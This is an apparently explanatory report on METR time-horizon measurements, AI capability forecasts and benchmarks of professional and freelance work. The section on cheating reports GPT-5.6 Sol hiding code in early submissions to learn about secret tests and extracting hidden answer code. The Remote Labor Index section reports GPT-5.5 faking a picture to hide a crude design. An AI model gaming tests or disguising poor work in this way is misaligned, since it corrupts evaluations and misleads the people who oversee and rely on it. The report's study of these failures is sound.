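Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long and had doubled every 213 days.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both horizons come from the same curve. If a new model improves only on the longest tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

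In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human completion time of 53 others, often because the old version was confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

| Model | Horizon with the first suite, minutes | Horizon with the revised suite, minutes |
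|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Nearly all the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made recent progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

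METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The choice of tasks can therefore change the recent trend by about a fifth, even when the same organisation chooses them and keeps most of the old ones.

### How far to trust a single horizon

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 can do most of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show its limits. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Its newer suite, from November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue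 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Choices in the analysis matter too. METR found a mistake of its own in early 2026: an extra term in the calculation had been making every curve too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a March note for METR, Alexander Barry then tried several reasonable changes to the method. These are some of his results for Opus 4.6:

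| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 h |
| Using the same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd, because giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. Models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises instead, from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours.

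Leaving out public tasks lowers the estimate a lot because of a handful of RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. The lower estimate shows how much a few tasks can change the result, but if the scores are legitimate, it isn't more accurate.

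The adjustment for errors corrects for inaccurate human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose times are too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. He is very unsure how large this effect is, and can't rule out any reduction in those horizons from zero to 60%.

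All these changes lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, but including failed human attempts could raise it. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, METR's average leaves the attempt out, even though the task would have taken that person longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. It also found that a consistent error in task times, as large as the typical difference between two people's times, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

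The 80% horizons are even more uncertain, since critics disagree about whether they are too long or too short. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that they are about ten times too long. Most of Barry's alternative curves give longer horizons than METR's, in some cases twice as long.

### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart gives the same vertical distance to every doubling, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether the two increases are equally hard for AI. They dropped the assumption that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

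Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 20 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon through most of this range, while the next tenfold increase requires a much larger one. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the older method did. Most of that gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are mainly models of the GPT-4 era, and some of their new horizons are outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the most capable models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

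Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, though their finding changes how we should read part of the chart. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they stretched that scale to match METR's, the two results were almost identical. METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its minutes are misleading.

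A forecaster who extends the trend line has a bigger problem, because nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length, between one week and one month, a small improvement in AI could move horizons from one week to one month. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons could grow slowly even while AI keeps improving at its usual rate.

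### Which criticisms affect the trend

An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. This is why ErnestScribbler could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Most criticisms of human timing concern this kind of error.

Errors that affect only long tasks, by contrast, distort only recent models' horizons. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has overestimated how long those tasks take humans, Opus 4.5's true horizon might be, for example, 160 minutes instead of 320. The horizon would then have doubled about 12 times instead of 13 in the 81 months between GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds,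 and Opus 4.5. The average doubling time over that period would rise only from 6.1 months to 6.6. But over the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it would rise from 3.7 months to 6.4, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which can't be tested with the public data. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

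A more radical objection comes from shash42 (2025), who argues in *How to game the METR plot* that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. The objection has some merit, because on a logarithmic scale each extra success among the harder tasks tends to multiply the horizon instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. But METR fits the curves without using release dates, so they don't determine how soon the next success will come. A commenter on the piece also points out that many other curves give the same exponential trend, and the alternatives proposed by Barry and by Nguyen and Fithian tend to confirm this.

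The trend is much faster if we compare AI with people's actual success rates. METR's timed professionals often failed, so a 50% success rate isn't necessarily worse than human performance on a long task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates the length of the longest tasks at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

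This comparison has the advantage of using human performance as an endpoint, but it relies on the weakest part of METR's data. METR encouraged participants to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and Kwa says participants often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task. Both would make people look less reliable than they are. The result is also very sensitive to small changes. If human and AI success rates fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a slight improvement in the AI greatly changes the task length at which the two curves cross.

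Even if METR's horizons were exactly right, we couldn't tell from them which kind of growth to expect. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the revised data and found that they match past results about equally well, but their predictions soon diverge.

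## Task length: how forecasts from the time horizon have fared

Forecasters began extending METR's trend as soon as it was published, so some of their predictions can already be checked. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the 50% horizon kept doubling about every seven months, AI would be able to do month-long software tasks around the end of the decade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour. Reaching 167 hours, a month of work, would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months, which gives mid-2029.

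AI has improved much faster than that. This table compares METR's estimates with what seven-month doublings from February 2025 would have given:

| Model | Expected horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 h 50 min | about 3.5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 h 25 min | about 5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 h 20 min | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 h 30 min | about 40 h |

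(The first three estimates come from the suite METR released in January 2026, and the last from its November suite.) On the original trend, AI would have reached 40 hours in March 2028, but AI got there about 18 months earlier. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had too few recent models to be sure.

Some people expected even faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for a very fast 2025 reasonably compelling, and says this might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours on the suite METR used then, and AI passed 8 hours about six months later. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

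The growth rate makes a big difference to the date of month-long tasks. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

3.8 × 7 months ≈ 27 months

3.8 × 3.6 months ≈ 14 months

AI would therefore reach a one-month horizon in about May 2028 at the old rate and April 2027 at the new one.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

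On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon AI would reach on software tasks like METR's by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model METR had measured was Opus 4.5, at around 5 hours. Extending the long-run trend from there gave just under 20 hours, and she added a few more because the recent trend seemed faster.

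Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was already about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, it had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, though they had worked from much more precise specifications than most software tasks come with. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

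GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon was near the top of Cotra's January range with three months of the year left. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 80 hours by the end of December, roughly three times her first median but still short of her second guess. Her January median was too low mostly because she assumed too slow a growth rate. Doubling every four months would have taken Opus 4.5's horizon to nearly 50 hours by the end of 2026, but she adjusted the long-run rate only slightly towards the recent one.

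### AI 2027's accelerating curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has task lengths growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling quicker than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the last. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a thousand, then take 21 months instead of 40. Even infinitely many doublings take only

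4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 27 months

so the horizon becomes infinite, as it would for AI that matched people at every task, a little over two years after the start. An exponential trend never gets that far.

*AI 2027*'s curve was too steep for 2025. In the discussion under tdo's 2025 post *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter read it as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, and the commenter doubted that any model would reach 4 hours in time. Opus 4.6's was still only about 70 minutes in February 2026. If the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, AI reached 4 hours around September 2026, about nine months late. Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by August 2025, when the best score was 75%.

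Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think their scenario was too slow in another respect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's recent estimate of the speed-up is right. They all now expect AI systems to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the one who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

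The two results are compatible, but together they weaken the case for forecasting from task length. If horizons grew more slowly than the scenario assumed and research still sped up sooner, a given speed-up requires a shorter horizon than forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the AI Futures Project had called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

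### When METR ran out of hard tasks

These forecasts became harder to score during 2026 because models could do nearly everything in the suite. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is wider than the range Cotra gave for the end of the year. The ends of the Opus 4.6 interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate and 25 months at the original one.

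METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already describes the January suite as nearly saturated. METR gave its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. By then it hadn't published horizons for several other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says an evaluation typically takes one or two weeks and that it lacks the capacity to test every release.

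Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. If METR counted such attempts as failures, it could mark the model down on tasks it might have been able to solve honestly, but counting them as successes would credit the model with tasks it hadn't solved honestly. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

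### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from its new suite of longer, more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

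Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so errors in them could again distort the recent growth rate. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours over seven months would then imply a doubling time of more than nine months. An error of that size is plausible for any one task, but the growth rate would fall this much only if METR had overestimated the times for most of the long tasks.

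The update also tested models' judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, links this weakness to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree.

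Models have improved at judgment too. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar must be fairly low, though, if METR found none of the designs useful. METR also has only a few judgment tasks, and it can't express this improvement as a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

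The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers. It is good evidence that AI can complete long technical tasks when someone has specified the goal, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can decide which work is worth doing.

### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

AI companies can also count how often agents succeed at the tasks their employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents now complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

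Results vary a lot by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and simpler to check.

We can roughly convert the 46% into a time horizon. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length of these tasks, and suppose that success falls with length as slowly as it did for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite (a slope of 0.60). Then:

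50% horizon = 2.8 ÷ (0.54 ÷ 0.46)^(1/0.60) ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon = 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.60) ≈ 13 minutes

The 50% horizon is about one-eighteenth of the one METR reports for GPT-6 Astra, which is a working week. An agent with such a curve completes nearly half of the tasks that take people three hours but fails many that take them half an hour.

Two months before publishing these results, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't give a success rate, so an agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks could still meet it by completing some that take days. The results are therefore compatible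 with the announcement, but few people would expect such an agent to work unsupervised.

### Naam's critique

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks forecasters should rely on company data like this instead of benchmark horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the two at 80% reliability, using OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He estimates that Google's horizon on real work is about 9 minutes. His central estimate for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes, and Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s curve is more than 110 times too high for either company.

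Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. Among the objections he answers is that the index may not be the ideal measure. The conversion looks most doubtful for the best model of 1 September. Its estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI. METR's update puts the 50% horizon of the later GPT-6 Astra at only about 40 hours. If that model's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of its 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models, it is 4 to 8 hours, or 20 to 40 times the OpenAI estimate. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore plausible, but 133 is probably much too high.

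Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. Suppose one task in ten is impossible. An agent must then complete 89% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With the slope used above, this cuts the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its true value. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, so this problem should affect its estimates less.

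The choice of tasks could bias the comparison in either direction. If researchers delegate only what they expect agents to manage, the success rate overstates what agents can do. It understates their ability if researchers do the easy parts themselves or combine them into larger requests. Researchers probably also delegate harder work as agents improve and they trust them more, so the success rate may rise slowly even while the agents are getting much better.

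The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's may refer to researchers who know their own code and would finish the same task sooner. On METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff. If the same ratio applies here, OpenAI's 12 minutes correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours, which removes a large part of the gap. This adjustment is rough because the ratio comes from a few tasks at one organisation.

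Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies he studied. He couldn't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and he criticises the company for that.

### Why real work goes worse

METR has long warned that its tasks are neater than most real work, and Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software tests it. Code can pass the tests and still be hard to read, poorly documented or a bad fit with the rest of the program. METR also reported in March 2026 that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not get into the projects' main code. An agent can therefore fail human review on a task that METR's original method counts as a success.

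In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

So Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean agents can reliably do many hours of ordinary work. But his title overstates the point, because METR's chart can be accurate about its own tasks and still be a poor guide to other work.

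For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons on real tasks are an eighteenth as long as METR's but double every 3.6 months, they reach any given length about 15 months later. If they double more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. Naam argues that they are doubling more slowly, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Faisal reports that, by Naam's figures, the gap has roughly tripled since June.

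OpenAI's success rates since March suggest faster growth. A rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success on tasks of the same length. With a slope of 0.60, the horizon grew almost sixfold. If that took about seven months, the horizon doubled roughly every three months, slightly faster than on METR's suite. With a steeper slope of 1, the doubling time is between four and five months. Both accounts could be right if most of the improvement came before June, or if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. A few months of data from one company are too little to show which trend will last.

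METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. This is some reason to expect time horizons on messier work to keep rising, but it doesn't show that they will rise at the same rate as those for software.

### Which length would count as human level

Forecasters have proposed several task lengths as milestones. The table shows when AI would reach each of them with 50% reliability, counting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026:

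| Length | Why it might matter | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days (24 hours) | OpenAI's "research intern" | already reached | already reached |
| Two weeks (80 hours) | may be enough for projects of any size | early 2027 | spring 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | Kwa and colleagues' milestone | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | *AI 2027* expects tasks of this length or more | mid-2028 | around the start of 2030 |

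The required reliability affects these dates as much as task length does. *AI 2027* has AI succeeding 80% of the time at tasks that take people years. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, it will reach one year 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is 12 months later at the faster rate and 23 months later at the slower one.

The two-week milestone comes from Cotra's argument that long tasks may not be a separate kind of challenge. Fixing a simple bug is a job for one person, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's programming is a little easier to divide, but the parts still affect one another. For a month-long project, a team can write a plan and share out the work, and nearly every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. Cotra compares this to a primary-school maths test with a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred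 30-second tasks.

If all long projects were like that, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, relying on careful records instead of one person's memory of the whole project. Agents can keep far more detailed records than human teams do because they cost little to run and don't tire of the work.

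Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People do better on a large project when they understand its purpose and how the parts fit together, and plans and task lists don't convey all of that. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. Some work may be impossible to divide, such as a mathematician's year-long struggle with a single hard problem.

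Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person. A month of work that ten people could finish in four days would then count as a four-day task, while the mathematician's problem would still count as a year. This would better measure the difficulty that comes from length itself. But METR already struggles to time individuals on long tasks, and hiring teams would cost far more.

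Any of these lengths would also have to specify the type of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen remain 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, an agent that can do a month of programming will have a horizon of about 1.7 to 4.2 hours when using ordinary office programs.

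## The share of human work that AI can do

Even a month-long time horizon in software would not show how much of all human work AI can do. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

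This scale has a clear endpoint and covers cooks and nurses as well as programmers. Nilsson also required that engineers build general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a new employee does, rather than a special machine for each job. Without that condition, single-purpose machines such as combine harvesters would count as progress towards human-level AI.

Nobody has run the test as he described it, since that would mean training machines for thousands of jobs and seeing whether employers kept them. Some researchers have instead estimated from job descriptions how much work AI could do. Others have given AI a sample of real work and paid people to judge the results.

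### Estimates from job descriptions

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. With colleagues at Oxford, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most sure about. They then described each occupation with nine variables from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. The variables cover three things they expected to be hard to automate: delicate or awkward physical work, creativity and social intelligence.

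A statistical model trained on the 70 labels used these variables to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers.

According to Osborne's slides on the study, the researchers randomly split the 70 occupations in half 100 times to test whether the model could predict labels it hadn't learned from. Success on this test shows only that the model reproduces the researchers' judgement, which could still be wrong. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* criticises the hand labels, on which every later step depends.

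In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They objected to Frey and Osborne's method because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in a survey of workers, about three quarters of these clerks reported some teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her co-authors therefore estimated a probability for each worker from the tasks that person reported, and kept the 70% threshold for high risk.

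The threshold makes the two results look further apart than they are. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers. Forty have jobs with a 90% chance of being automatable, and 60 have jobs with a 60% chance. The average is 72%, so Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 at high risk. Rating each worker separately puts only 40 at high risk, even though nobody's risk has changed. So the fall from 47% to 9% doesn't mean that machines can do only a fifth as much work.

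Language models needed new estimates, because they can do some of the creative and social tasks that Frey and Osborne had treated as obstacles. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated individual tasks. They called a task "exposed" if a language model would at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. By their estimate, a chatbot alone would do this for about 15% of all tasks in the US economy, and software built around language models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. (The match with Frey and Osborne's 47% is a coincidence, since one figure counts jobs and the other counts tasks.)

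Calling a task exposed is a much weaker claim than saying AI can automate it. A person may still need half the original time to do an exposed task, and the ratings don't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. The ratings came from GPT-4 and people who knew language models well, so they weren't based on much experience of most of the jobs.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

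Frey and Osborne thought the high-risk jobs might become automatable within "a decade or two", or between 2023 and 2033. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. Many of the high-risk occupations grew too. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of heavy-truck drivers (79% probability) rose from about 1.6 to 2.0 million, and the number of accountants and auditors (94%) from about 1.2 to 1.4 million. The number of cashiers (97%) stayed near 3.3 million, while the number of telemarketers (99%) fell by more than half.

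The ranking had some predictive value across many occupations. Georgieff and Milanez (2021) examined 21 countries for the OECD, using a measure of automation risk derived from Frey and Osborne's. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

Employment figures aren't quite a fair test of Frey and Osborne's estimates, which were about what computers would be able to do, not what employers would do with them. Some of the individual probabilities are stronger evidence against the estimates. Frey and Osborne gave graphic designers an 8% chance of automation, writers and software developers about 4%, and roofers 90%. Language models now produce text, pictures and software in huge quantities, while roofing still depends on people. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 made much the same mistake, expecting robots to advance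 sooner than they did and underestimating how soon AI would write text and code.

Frey and Osborne revisited their work in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*. They accepted that creativity and social intelligence had become weaker obstacles to automation, at least for work done at a distance, but argued that face-to-face contact still protects many jobs. They also expected AI to let less skilled people produce competent writing and design, which would increase competition among workers without necessarily replacing them. The reappraisal is sensible, but it shows how fragile the original method was, because a mistake about which abilities are hard for machines affects the estimates for hundreds of occupations.

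### GDPval: grading AI against professionals

By 2025, AI was good enough that researchers could give it professional work and judge the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the five occupations with the largest total wages among those that consist mostly of computer work. After accounting for overlaps, this gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts.

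People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. The 220 tasks used for the published comparisons take an expert nearly seven hours each on average.

Other experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour. Some graders may have guessed anyway, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better.

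Human level on this scale is about 50%. If AI and professionals did equally good work, graders would prefer each equally often, and ties would push the AI's score a little above 50%. OpenAI later reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so AI had passed the professionals on these tasks within half a year of the test's publication. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

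A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When experts re-rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they judged most of it usable or better than the human's, but about 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that was "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, so nearly 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic. An employer would probably dismiss a person with that record, however good the rest of their work was.

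The tasks are also tidier than most office work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's private software. They also put everything the model needed in the request. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find particular data.

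### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses a sample of 240 past freelance projects. The researchers bought the projects or got permission to use them, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the files supplied and the work a professional delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs, music editing and data analysis. They took people 28.9 hours on average (the median was 11.5) and had a median price of $200.

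Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Other agents often failed in basic ways, for example by delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

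The rate then rose very quickly:

| AI system | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first half of 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The last result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first figure reported for Fable 5 was 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed every remaining project.

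Part of the rise came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July setup, in which each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. This help is legitimate because a company using AI could provide it too, but it means the change from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves improved. The July setup was already generous, so further improvements to it probably explain less of the increase since then.

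Because human judges are expensive, the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so relying on automatic grading would have overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see how crude the actual design was.

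### Why the results differed so much in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who read only one of the two papers could have concluded that AI was close to matching professionals or that it could do almost nothing, depending on which paper they read.

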